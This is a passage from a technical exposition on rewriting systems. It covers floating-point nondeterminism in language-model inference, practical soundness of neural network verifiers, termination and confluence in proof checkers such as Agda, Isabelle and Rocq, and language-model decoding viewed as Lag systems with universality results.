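- ((u · y) + (u · z)) + ((v · y) + (v · z))

Neither arrangement is simpler, and a rule in either direction could prevent termination, just as x + y → y + x can.

Second, completion may add rules forever. Amadio gives the equations x + 0 = x, s(x + y) = x + s(y) and x + s(0) = s(x). Read from left to right, the last two overlap on s(x + s(0)), which can become either x + s(s(0)) or s(s(x)). Completion therefore adds the rule x + s(s(0)) → s(s(x)), which creates the same problem with one more s, and so on without end. Reversing the second equation to x + s(y) → s(x + y) solves the problem. People who use completion often have to make such choices by hand.

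A finite convergent system provides an algorithm for deciding whether two terms are equal. For some theories no such algorithm exists, so they have no finite convergent system, whichever direction is chosen for each equation.

Rules that are confluent but do not terminate can still help to prove equalities, if there is a good strategy for choosing steps. When there are only countably many terms (no more than there are natural numbers), one can fix a single next step for each term so that any two equal terms eventually reach the same term. For some larger confluent systems this is impossible. Ivanov (2026), in the workshop proceedings *Rewriting Logic and its Applications*, proves that a system of the smallest uncountable size is confluent exactly when it has a strategy under which any two equal terms can reach the same term, with each passing at most one point where the strategy leaves a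 choice. Ivanov checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, in about 2,700 lines. The result covers systems as large as the set of real numbers only under the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. There may also be uncountably many options at the point of choice, so the strategy can guide mathematical reasoning, but a program could not simply run through it.

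### Rounded sums

Adding up a list of numbers is also a rewriting process. Each step replaces two neighbouring numbers with their sum, until one number is left. The process terminates because each step shortens the list. Its critical pairs come from three neighbours x, y and z, where a step can add either the first two or the last two. These pairs join if (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), which is the associative law.

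*Partial monoids* (Poinsot, Duchamp and Tollu, 2010) studies this connection for operations that may be undefined for some pairs. One of its examples joins two words only if they have no letter in common. The list (a, b, a) can become (ab, a) or (a, ba), and neither can be reduced further, so the system is not confluent. The paper's solution is to always combine the leftmost pair that can be combined. The rules remain non-confluent, but a program that follows this order always returns the same answer.

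Real numbers satisfy the associative law, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by Horace He that this AI company published in September 2025, gives a more extreme example in ordinary computer arithmetic, where 1e20 stands for 10²⁰:

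- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any digit the computer keeps of 1e20, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, which produced 102 different results. All were extremely close to zero, and in most programs nobody would notice the difference.

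### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model adds long lists of rounded numbers to compute the score of every possible next token. With greedy decoding, commercial services and open-source inference software should always return the same text for the same prompt, but they do not.

Thinking Machines argues that the variation in output does not come from a graphics processor's (GPU's) parallel cores adding their results in whatever order they finish, though this is a common explanation. Some GPU programs do work that way, but the calculation that takes a language model from its input to its scores normally does not. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit.

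A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size changes with demand. If a batch is large, each core can do all the additions for one request. If it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds up the partial sums. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control who else is using the service, so to them the answers seem to vary at random.

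To see how much a model's answers vary, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most frequent appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", so from there the model was continuing two different texts. Presumably the two continuations had nearly equal scores, and a small rounding difference was enough to reverse their order.

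The remedy is to fix the order of additions, as Poinsot and colleagues do with their leftmost rule. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant GPU programs so that the grouping of each sum no longer depends on the batch. The hardest part was attention, where the model combines information from all earlier tokens. Ordinary software splits this long sum into as many pieces as it needs to use all the GPU's cores. The new version fixes the piece size instead, so a sum over 1,000 entries is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

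Deterministic software is slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. Thinking Machines had not put much work into optimisation, so the remaining slowdown of about 60% could be reduced further.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this approach requires new GPU programs and slows down every request, including those that don't need reproducible answers. Their system generates tokens with the fast standard software and then recomputes them in a fixed order. It keeps the tokens that are certain to be the same in every run, and goes back and replaces the others. It does this extra computation only for requests that require reproducibility.

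Differences in rounding can also change a model's test score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, reports experiments that varied only the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. With greedy decoding and 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. Rounding may also explain why Oladri and colleagues got different results when they ran the same model twice with greedy decoding.

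The NeurIPS paper's remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's weights as 16-bit numbers but calculates with 32-bit ones. This makes the differences much smaller, and so less likely to change which token has the highest score. Some remain because 32-bit addition is not associative either.

Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, where one program runs the model to generate answers and another recalculates how probable those answers were. If the two programs round differently, they are in effect using slightly different models. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the software corrected for this mismatch. When both programs produced identical numbers, training went smoothly without the correction.

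### Proofs about the network that actually runs

Neural network verifiers usually prove statements about a function on the real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-valued network. It is practically sound if everything it proves is also true of every output the deployed network can produce, given its number format and the orders in which it may add numbers. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

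Many verifiers calculate with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the exact value always lies in between. For example, if such a verifier evaluates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20), the large numbers cancel exactly and the interval contains only 0.1. A deployed program that adds from left to right, as (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier also adds from left to right, its interval runs from 0 to 16,384. That interval contains both results but is too wide to be very useful.

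The theorem generalises the example to any deployed system that uses standard floating-point numbers, with any fixed rounding mode, and may add in any order. For every such system, there are inputs, and an order for the verifier's own calculation, for which the verifier's interval misses a value that the system can return. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed system would still round.

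A verifier can avoid the problem by calculating in the right order. Szász and colleagues show that an interval calculation covers the lowest possible result if it follows the order that produces this result, and likewise for the highest. But there seems to be no easy way to find these orders. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest or by absolute value does not always yield the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, in which case there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

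Szász and colleagues also tested eight well-known verifiers on networks for recognising handwritten digits, which they had designed to behave differently under different arithmetic. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. None of the verifiers was practically sound. All eight missed the dependence on precision and the most difficult of three dependences on the order of addition. All eight detected the easiest, and four detected the intermediate one, which the researchers put down to luck.

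The most difficult network behaved normally in all eight hardware and software environments tested, so the failure that the verifiers missed there was possible but never observed. The tests also don't measure how often rounding would break a proven property of a network that nobody designed to mislead. They matter most when the person supplying a network has a reason to deceive the person verifying it.

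Szász and colleagues describe what would make a practically sound verifier feasible, though they do not offer one. If the deployed system always adds in the same known order, interval calculations are sound for it when they use that order and the same precision and rounding. GPU programs like those of Thinking Machines would therefore help with verification as well as reproducibility. But the proof would hold only for that set-up, since a different GPU or software version may add in a different order.

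A verifier could also allow for every order by widening its intervals. According to textbook error analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) in any order, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. This margin is tiny for ordinary sums, but for 0.1, 1e20 and −1e20 it is about 44,000, so the verifier would be sound but could prove almost nothing about the result.

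The other option is to switch to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.001. Adding these numbers amounts to adding whole numbers, which is associative as long as the total stays within range, so every order gives the same sum. Products still need rounding, but by a bounded amount that a verifier can take into account. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to practically sound verification. But one step size has to suit every number in a calculation, whereas floating-point numbers can represent very large and very small values with the same number of significant digits.

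## Why proof checkers require termination and confluence

Many steps in a proof are just calculation. A proof that 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 would need 1,001 steps if it had to list every use of the two addition rules. Many proof checkers compare the normal forms of the two sides, so the user doesn't have to write out these steps. This test is reliable if the rules are convergent (terminating and confluent).

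Agda, Dedukti and Rocq (formerly Coq) treat a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. Types can contain calculations, so the checker routinely has to normalise two types to find out whether they are the same. For example, "list of length 2 + 1" and "list of length 3" are different expressions, but a function that expects the second should also accept the first.

A proof checker that tests equality by comparing normal forms may run forever if the rules don't terminate, and may declare equal terms different if the rules aren't confluent. For example, the rules a → b and a → c make b and c equal, since both equal a. But b and c are different normal forms, so the checker rejects b = c. Any equation the checker accepts still holds, even without termination or confluence, because terms that rewrite to a common term are equal.

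In a typed system, a failure of confluence does more damage. Cockx, Tabareau and Winterhalter (2020), in *The Taming of the Rew*, introduce a new type A with two rules, where N is the type of natural numbers and B the type of truth values:

- A → (N → N)
- A → (N → B)

Both function types now equal A, so they equal each other. The function λx. x, which returns its input, has type N → N and therefore also N → B. Applying it to 0 gives a term of type B, but this term reduces to 0, which is not a truth value. The rules therefore break subject reduction, the property that rewriting a term preserves its type.

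### A definition that proves 0 = 1

Requiring termination also prevents contradictions when equations define functions. Suppose that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL accepted f(x) = f(x) + 1 as the definition of a function on the natural numbers. Krauss's *Defining Recursive Functions in Isabelle/HOL* points out that subtracting f(x) from both sides would prove 0 = 1. Every other statement would then be provable too. The subtraction would be valid even though a program computing f(0) would never return anything, because Isabelle's logic assumes that every function has a value for every input. Lean, another proof assistant, requires termination for the same reason.

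Isabelle tries to prove termination automatically. If that fails, the user supplies a decreasing measure. One of Krauss's example functions adds up the numbers from i to N by calling itself with i + 1 in place of i. Neither argument gets smaller, but the measure N + 1 − i does.

Isabelle also has a requirement resembling confluence, that two equations in a definition may apply to the same input only if they give the same result. A definition therefore cannot contain both f(x) = True and f(x) = False. Krauss defines "and" for three truth values (true, false and uncertain) with five equations. One turns And(T, p) into p, and another turns And(p, F) into F. Both apply to And(T, F), and both give F. Isabelle requires a proof of agreement for all 15 pairs of equations, including each equation paired with itself, and a proof that the equations cover every case.

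Rewrite rules that a user adds to a checker are less dangerous than definitions. According to the manual page Agda's *Rewriting*, confluent rules cannot make the logic inconsistent even if they don't terminate. This is because Agda accepts a rule only if the user first supplies the corresponding equation, as a theorem or as an assumption. For example, the rule f(x) → f(x) + 1 is confluent on its own and contradicts arithmetic just as the definition does. No theorem of arithmetic provides f(x) = f(x) + 1, so the user would have to assume it. That assumption is inconsistent even without rewriting, and a reader can notice it, whereas a bad definition leaves no such assumption behind. Cockx and colleagues prove that the logic remains consistent if there are actual functions for which all the rules are provable equations, whether or not the rewriting stops.

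### Adding rules in Agda, Dedukti and Rocq

Users add rewrite rules because the built-in ones often stop simplifying too early. With the usual definition of addition, Agda simplifies 0 + m to m, but it cannot simplify m + 0, since m could be zero or a successor. A user can prove m + 0 = m and m + s(n) = s(m + n) by induction and then register both equations as rewrite rules. With these rules, the proof that m + n = n + m takes two lines.

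Agda checks confluence only if the user turns the check on. The check cannot rely on Newman's lemma, because Agda does not test whether rewrite rules terminate. Instead it uses parallel steps, which can apply rules in several places of a term at once. Every term t must have a term t* that t can be rewritten to in one parallel step, and every term that t rewrites to in one parallel step must also rewrite to t* in one parallel step. Cockx and colleagues call this the triangle property. It implies confluence even if the rules do not terminate, because any two terms that t rewrites to in one parallel step can both be rewritten to t*.

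The four addition rules are confluent but fail this test. They turn s(m) + s(n) into either s(m + s(n)) or s(s(m) + n), and both need another step to reach s(s(m + n)). Neither result can reach the other, and no single parallel step leads from the original term to s(s(m + n)). The user therefore has to add the rule s(m) + s(n) → s(s(m + n)), which provides that single step without changing any answers.

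Dedukti can check proofs from other proof systems once researchers encode those systems' logics as rewrite rules. *Dedukti* (2023) explains that its type-checking algorithm relies on both termination and confluence. Dedukti does not check confluence itself, but exports the rules in a format that outside confluence checkers can read. *Dependency Pairs Termination in Dependent Type Theory Modulo Rewriting* (2019) provides a termination test for such rules. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) notes that confluence and type preservation are both undecidable in general, though a program can check sufficient conditions.

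One such condition is that the rules have no critical pairs and no left side repeats a variable. This guarantees confluence even without termination, and it excludes Huet's example from the previous section, where x occurs twice in the left side f(x, x). *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* (2026) relies on this condition for an encoding of higher-order logic. The encoding adds equality and the axioms of the logic as declarations without new rewrite rules, so an earlier confluence proof still applies.

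Rocq leaves more to the user, since it checks its *rewrite rules* for neither confluence nor termination and only prints a warning if a rule seems to change the type of a term. The version 9.1 manual calls the feature "highly experimental", and users must turn on a special option to enable it. The option also disables Rocq's two fastest evaluation programs, because a badly typed term could crash them or make them run injected code. The developers plan to add a confluence check based on the triangle property.

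### What Maude requires of equations

In Maude, equations are the program, so the requirements are stricter. Durán and colleagues require the equations to be sort-decreasing as well as terminating and confluent. A sort is a type that can have subtypes. For example, the nonzero numbers are a subtype of the numbers. Equations are sort-decreasing if simplifying a term never makes its sort less specific. When Maude reads 3 / (2 − 7), it cannot yet rule out a zero divisor, so it gives the expression a provisional sort for possible errors. Simplification produces −3/5, to which Maude gives the sort of nonzero rational numbers. If an equation could make a term's sort less specific, a rule for nonzero numbers might apply to the term before a simplification step but not after.

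Durán and Meseguer (2012), in *On the Church-Rosser and Coherence Properties of Conditional Order-Sorted Rewrite Theories*, describe the Church-Rosser Checker, a tool that checks terminating equations for confluence and sort-decreasingness. It computes the critical pairs and reports those it cannot join. Durán and Meseguer deliberately leave out completion because they reason that a Maude specification is a program its author has probably tested, and that an unresolved pair usually calls for more reasoning, not a different program.

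The addition rules show how an unresolved pair can be harmless. Suppose we add a rule that moves brackets to the left, x + (y + z) → (x + y) + z. The term x + (0 + z) then becomes x + z by the zero rule or (x + 0) + z by the new one. No rule simplifies x + 0 while x is a variable, so the pair does not join. But a running program adds particular numbers, and n + 0 rewrites to n for every number n. The rules are ground confluent, meaning confluent for terms without variables. This is enough for the program to work, so completion would add an unnecessary rule.

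The tool can resolve most critical pairs automatically. For a specification of finite sets, it generated 1,027 pairs and joined 1,001 of them by rewriting. It resolved 20 more by further automated reasoning, leaving six for the user.

### Equations and transition rules

Many systems have no single correct result. From one chess position, different moves lead to different positions, which are not equal. Rewriting logic, the theory behind Maude, therefore separates equations from transition rules. The equations must be convergent, and they determine which expressions describe the same state. The transition rules describe how a state can change, and they may run forever or lead to different results.

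Durán and colleagues illustrate this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three posts without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If Maude just keeps applying the rule for moving a disk, it returns to earlier arrangements and never stops. But three disks allow only 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 arrangements, because each disk can be on any post and the disks on a post must be in order of size. Maude's search command records the arrangements it has visited, so it finds all 27, including the solution, and stops.

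Transition rules must also be coherent with the equations, meaning that any transition available from a term is also available, up to equality, from its normal form. Meseguer explains in *Twenty Years of Rewriting Logic* that Maude normalises a state with the equations, applies a transition rule, then normalises again. Suppose an equation turns a into b and the only transition rule turns a into c. Since a and b describe the same state, that state can change into c. But Maude replaces a with b first, finds no transition rule for b, and misses the change. Adding a transition rule from b to c would restore coherence.

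### A neural network in Maude

Santos-García, Palomino and Verdejo (2008), in *Neural Networks in Maude*, wrote a small neural network as transition rules. Each neuron is an object with a value, a threshold and a flag that shows whether it has finished. Each connection, or link, is an object with a weight and a flag that shows whether the network has used it. Two rules do most of the work:

- "feedForward" takes an unused link from a finished neuron to an unfinished one, multiplies the first neuron's value by the link's weight, adds the product to the second neuron's value and marks the link as used.
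- "sygmoid" (the paper's spelling) subtracts an unfinished neuron's threshold from its value, applies an S-shaped function to the result and marks the neuron as finished.

A pass through the network terminates because each step changes one flag from 0 to 1 and neither rule changes it back, so the number of flags at 0 decreases every time. This shows termination only for a single pass, since other rules reset the flags before the next input.

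The two rules are not confluent. Suppose a neuron has threshold 0 and two incoming links, each with weight 1 and each from a neuron with value 1. If the S-shaped function is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the correct output is its value at 2, about 0.88. But the rules also allow "sygmoid" to apply after only one link has delivered its value, which gives 0.73, or before either has, which gives 0.5. The neuron then counts as finished, so the remaining links can no longer change it.

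Santos-García and colleagues solve this with strategies, separate instructions that control when each rule may apply. Their strategy applies "feedForward" to one layer until no unused link remains, then applies "sygmoid" to the neurons that received the values, before moving to the next layer. Maude can still process the links within a layer in any order, which affects the result only through rounding. Training requires seven more rules, applied in a fixed order. These rules keep the new weights separate from the old ones until the end because the error calculation still uses the old weights.

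The researchers tested the Maude version on data from an earlier project on diagnosing the eye disease glaucoma, whose network had been written in the numerical software MATLAB. The Maude version gave the same results but was much slower. Moving calculations from transition rules into equations made it faster, since Maude runs equations more efficiently and does not have to consider alternative outcomes for them. The new version was still too slow to compete with MATLAB, and the researchers found it less natural to read.

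### Does this rule out learned components?

The requirements of proof checkers suggest an argument that they cannot deal with learned components at all:

1. Proof checkers decide whether two expressions are equal by reducing them to normal form.
2. This works only if the rules are convergent.
3. Learned components do not come as convergent rules.
4. Proof checkers therefore cannot check statements about learned components.

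The conclusion is false, and a network from the first section is enough to refute it:

N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24 · ρ(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · ρ(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · ρ(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

Since ρ never returns a negative number and the three factors in front of it are positive, the output is at least 0.07 for all of the infinitely many inputs. A proof checker can verify this argument without reducing N(x₁, x₂) to a normal form, because checkers can verify inferences from facts such as ρ(x) ≥ 0 as well as normalise terms.

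A proof checker can verify claims about a network without using the network's formula. Lean's manual page *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* describes a precedent in functions marked "partial". Lean accepts such a function without a termination proof if its result type has at least one value, but treats it as opaque, so proofs cannot use its definition. A user can treat a network in the same way and add an assumption about its output. For example, if N(x) always lies between 0 and 5, then 2 · N(x) + 1 lies between 1 and 11, whatever the weights are. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which another tool has to establish. The specification language Vehicle follows this approach, and some network verifiers produce certificates that a checker can examine.

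The second premise is true only if the equality test must always finish with the right answer. A checker can be useful without such a test, as long as it never accepts a false statement. Cockx and colleagues show that when rules are confluent but do not terminate, the test may not finish, but any answer it gives is correct.

The third premise fails for a single pass through a network. A feedforward pass performs a fixed number of multiplications, additions and applications of ρ, so it always stops. If the arithmetic is exact, the formula for N and the usual rules of arithmetic form a convergent system. On the input (3, 2), the three applications of ρ give 1.39, 1.96 and 1.03, and a checker can prove N(3, 2) = 3.0491 by normalising the left side. For a deployed network, the rules would also have to describe the rounding and the order of the additions. Other computable functions can be handled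 the same way, because every computable data type can be specified by finitely many confluent and terminating equations, according to a theorem by Bergstra and Tucker that Meseguer cites. A language model generates text by repeating the pass in a loop, which may not end.

These convergent rules are of limited use, however, because they determine the network's output for only one input at a time. If x₁ and x₂ remain variables, the calculation stops at terms such as ρ(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), because simplifying ρ requires knowing whether its argument is negative. The addition rules also get stuck on x + 0, but in that case a short induction proves x + 0 = x for every x from two easily understood rules.

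The Maude model also has two main rules, but they are the same for every network of its kind. Everything the network has learned about glaucoma is in the weights. If these were replaced with random numbers, a pass through the network would still terminate, but the diagnoses would be worthless. Termination and confluence guarantee that a network gives exactly one output for each input. Proving that the output is right also requires a specification of what the network is supposed to do, such as a short set of rules, and a way to connect that specification to the weights, and a trained network comes with neither.

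## Language-model decoding as a string rewriting system

The loop in which a language model generates text also rewrites strings, in this case strings of tokens. Its rules have the same form as those of Lag systems, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963 as a variation on the tag systems that Emil Post had published twenty years earlier.

### Lag systems

A Lag system has a finite alphabet, a context length N, and a finite set of rules x₁…x_N → y. The left side is a sequence of N symbols and the output y is a string. Each step does three things:

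1. It finds the rule whose left side equals the first N symbols of the current string.
2. It appends that rule's output to the end of the string.
3. It deletes the first symbol of the string.

The system halts when it produces a designated halt symbol or when no rule matches, for instance because fewer than N symbols are left. A Lag rule applies only at the front of the string and adds its output to the back, whereas the rules of earlier sections could apply anywhere in a term and put the result in the same place. With N = 2, a step is x₁x₂w → x₂wy, where w is the rest of the string and y is the rule's output.

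Here is a small system with three symbols, a, b and the halt symbol h:

- aa → a
- ab → b
- ba → b
- bb → h

Starting from aab, it runs as follows:

| String | Matching rule | Next string |
|---|---|---|
| aab | aa → a | aba |
| aba | ab → b | bab |
| bab | ba → b | abb |
| abb | ab → b | bbb |
| bbb | bb → h | bbh (halts) |

The b spreads to neighbouring positions until the string starts with bb. Given any string of two or more symbols, each an a or a b, the system halts if and only if the string contains a b. On aaa, it deletes an a and appends an a forever.

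### One rule for every context

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observe that language models generate text in the same way. They assume that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same context always produces the same output, which greedy decoding with fixed random seeds is meant to ensure. They prove that for every such model with a context of N tokens, there is a Lag system with the same contexts and outputs at every step, starting from any string of at least N tokens.

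In the proof, the Lag system has one rule for every possible sequence of N tokens, with that sequence on the left and the model's output on the right. The model and the Lag system start with the same string. If they agree before a step, they read the same N tokens and append the same output, so they still agree afterwards. The only difference is that the model's software moves its window forward by one token where the Lag system deletes one.

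*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) fills prompts shorter than N tokens with a special padding token, so the string has exactly N tokens. If each step appends one token, the deleted token is the one that leaves the window, and the Lag system reproduces ordinary text generation.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, this construction needs 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rules. In a similar count for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) finds about 10⁹⁶³² combinations of a context and a next token, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Most of these contexts are gibberish, as *Memory as a Markov Matrix* points out, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow any given text, there would still be about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ sensible contexts of 1,000 tokens.

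The two addition rules cover infinitely many sums because x and y can stand for any term. A language model's Lag system is large, and its rules also have no variables that stand for tokens. Replacing "big" with "large" in a prompt therefore selects a different rule, and nothing in the table connects the two rules. Each entry can be filled in only by running the network, so the table represents the model exactly without explaining how it works.

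For a very small model, one can at least write the table down. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny network on a sequence of 40 binary digits in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. With two possible tokens and contexts of up to three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, and they recorded the network's output probabilities for all of them.

### One successor or many

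In a deterministic Lag system, at most one rule matches any string, so each string has at most one successor. Any two strings reachable from the same start lie on a single path, and the earlier one rewrites to the later one. The system is therefore confluent, and there are no critical pairs to check.

Random sampling removes this property. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so each context has T possible successors, where T is the vocabulary size. Two runs from the same prompt can end in different texts, both of which are normal forms of that prompt. Rounding differences can have the same effect under greedy decoding.

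Zekri and colleagues prove that if sampling never stops, the probability of finding a particular text in the window approaches a value that does not depend on the prompt. Their toy model took about 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2. The theorem has little practical meaning for a large model, because the speed it guarantees depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in as many steps as the window has tokens. With 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, that probability is at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

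### When decoding halts

With an ordinary sliding window and greedy decoding, the next window depends only on the current one. There are finitely many windows, so the model must eventually either halt or return to an earlier window and loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable, because we can run the model and record its windows until it halts or repeats one. In the example above, this could take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps.

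The window may repeat much sooner, and a repeat proves that the run will never end. Suppose a model with a window of 1,000 tokens starts to repeat a passage of 30 tokens word for word. After 1,030 tokens of repetition, the window is identical to the one 30 steps earlier, and greedy decoding cannot leave the loop. The repetition count that Pipis and colleagues used to detect loops is weaker evidence, because other text may still be in the window and the output may change once that text has moved out. But they also report that each repetition makes the model assign a higher probability to the next one, so an escape becomes less likely with time.

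Sampling makes endless runs improbable. The stop token has positive probability in every context, and there are finitely many contexts, so there is a smallest such probability, p. The chance that a run is still going after k steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. This argument fails if the software discards improbable tokens before sampling, which is common.

An ordinary sliding window leaves out the beginning of any input longer than the window. To study inputs of any length, Schuurmans and colleagues define two other procedures. In generalized decoding, the window starts at the beginning of the input and moves forward by one token per step, and the model appends each new token to the end of the whole string. They admit that this may look peculiar, because models are trained to predict the token directly after the window. Extended decoding works the same way, except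 that the model can append more than one token per step.

Halting remains decidable for inputs of any length under generalized decoding, because each step uses up one token and appends one. A string of n tokens therefore keeps its length, and there are only Tⁿ such strings, so running the system until it halts or repeats a string still settles whether it halts. Halting becomes undecidable once a step can append two tokens while using up one. The string can then grow without limit, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system can simulate any computer program, even with a context of two symbols.

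If the rule aa → a in the small system above becomes aa → aaa, then aaa turns into aaaa, then aaaaa, and so on. No string ever repeats, so waiting for a repeat no longer works. This system clearly runs forever, but no algorithm can decide for every system and every input whether rewriting ever stops.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compare several ways in which the software around a model can manage its context. One is familiar from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which replace earlier text with a summary when the window fills up. A system that relies on summaries alone has a constant amount of memory, however long its input. It cannot reliably check whether x + y = z for binary numbers of any length. The computational power of each arrangement also settles whether halting is decidable:

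| What the software does | Available memory | Is halting decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | Constant | Yes |
| Uses up one token and appends one | Proportional to the input | Yes |
| Uses up one token and appends one or two | Unlimited | No |
| Lets the model read and write external storage | Unlimited | No |

The table applies to deterministic decoding by a model with a fixed window and fixed precision. Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects computational power more than the model does. In the extreme case, an agent that can run Python programs can compute anything Python can, whatever model it uses.

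Cui and colleagues also criticise the common claim that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation. Many proofs of this use a longer window or more precise numbers for longer inputs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the number of weights and their precision fixed and lets only the window grow. It proves that with a window of length s, at least as long as the input, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. Cui and colleagues accept such results as statements about the resources a computation needs, but object that they describe a family of models, one for each window length. Li and Wang could answer that these models differ only in how they encode token positions, which follows an explicit formula.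 Cui and colleagues' description is more accurate, though, for a model already released with a fixed window.

### A universal system with 2,027 rules

To show that an existing model can carry out any computation, Schuurmans and colleagues needed a rule set small enough to test. They started from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves one cell left or right at each step. The machine they used, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009, has 15 states and two tape symbols. It is universal, so it can run any other Turing machine when given a suitable description of that machine on its tape.

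Schuurmans and colleagues translated this machine into a Lag system with a context of two. The string holds the tape's contents. Each symbol in the string combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if it is at that cell, and a control mark. Most steps just move the first symbol to the end, so the tape rotates.

Moving right takes far more steps than moving left in this system. Each step replaces the first symbol with a new one that depends only on that symbol and its right neighbour, so information can pass only from right to left. To reach the cell on its right, a mark has to travel all the way around the string in the other direction, while other marks record where it started. For a string of n symbols, a move to the left takes 2n steps and a move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right takes 980,400, and every step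 is a call to the language model.

The complete system has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Most of the rules, 2,011 of them, append one symbol. The other 16 append two, which adds a blank cell when the machine reaches the end of the tape. Schuurmans and colleagues generated the rules from a short list of patterns with variables, which makes this rule table very different from a trained model's. One pattern moves the first symbol to the end whenever neither of the first two symbols carries a state or a mark. A reader can understand these patterns and follow the proof that they simulate the machine.

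### Testing a model on every rule

In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 2,027 rules. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put the entire rule set into a fixed system prompt. At each step, the model receives this prompt followed by the first two symbols of the string. It replies with one or two symbols and a stop token. An outside program discards the stop token, appends the rest to the string and moves the two-symbol window forward by one symbol.

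Schuurmans and colleagues tested the model by giving it the left side of every rule and comparing its reply with the right side. After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which all 2,027 replies were correct. If every step is correct, a computation of any length is also correct, by the same induction that proves the equivalence with Lag systems. They conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro, used in this way, is a general-purpose computer.

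Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, use a smaller rule set for the same Turing machine, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, 14 of which append two symbols. The researchers first tested a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat that test. They then used Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published. An automated search revised the system prompt based on the rules the model had got wrong, until Llama 4 gave the correct reply for all 1,857.

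Tuning the prompt on the test questions is acceptable here because the 1,857 left sides are all the contexts that can come up in a correct run before the machine halts. In most evaluations, such tuning would make the result worthless, because the evaluators want to know how the model does on new questions.

A codebook translates between the symbols of the Lag system and the model's tokens. It must give every symbol a different code so that a program can translate the model's replies back into symbols. For Llama 4, the researchers assigned the codes by hand.

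### Untrained networks

Lewandowski and colleagues also obtained the result for untrained networks. Each network had fixed random weights and no system prompt. Instead, they trained two additional networks, one to turn symbols into vectors and the other to turn vectors back into symbols, to find a codebook with which the random network would follow all 1,857 rules.

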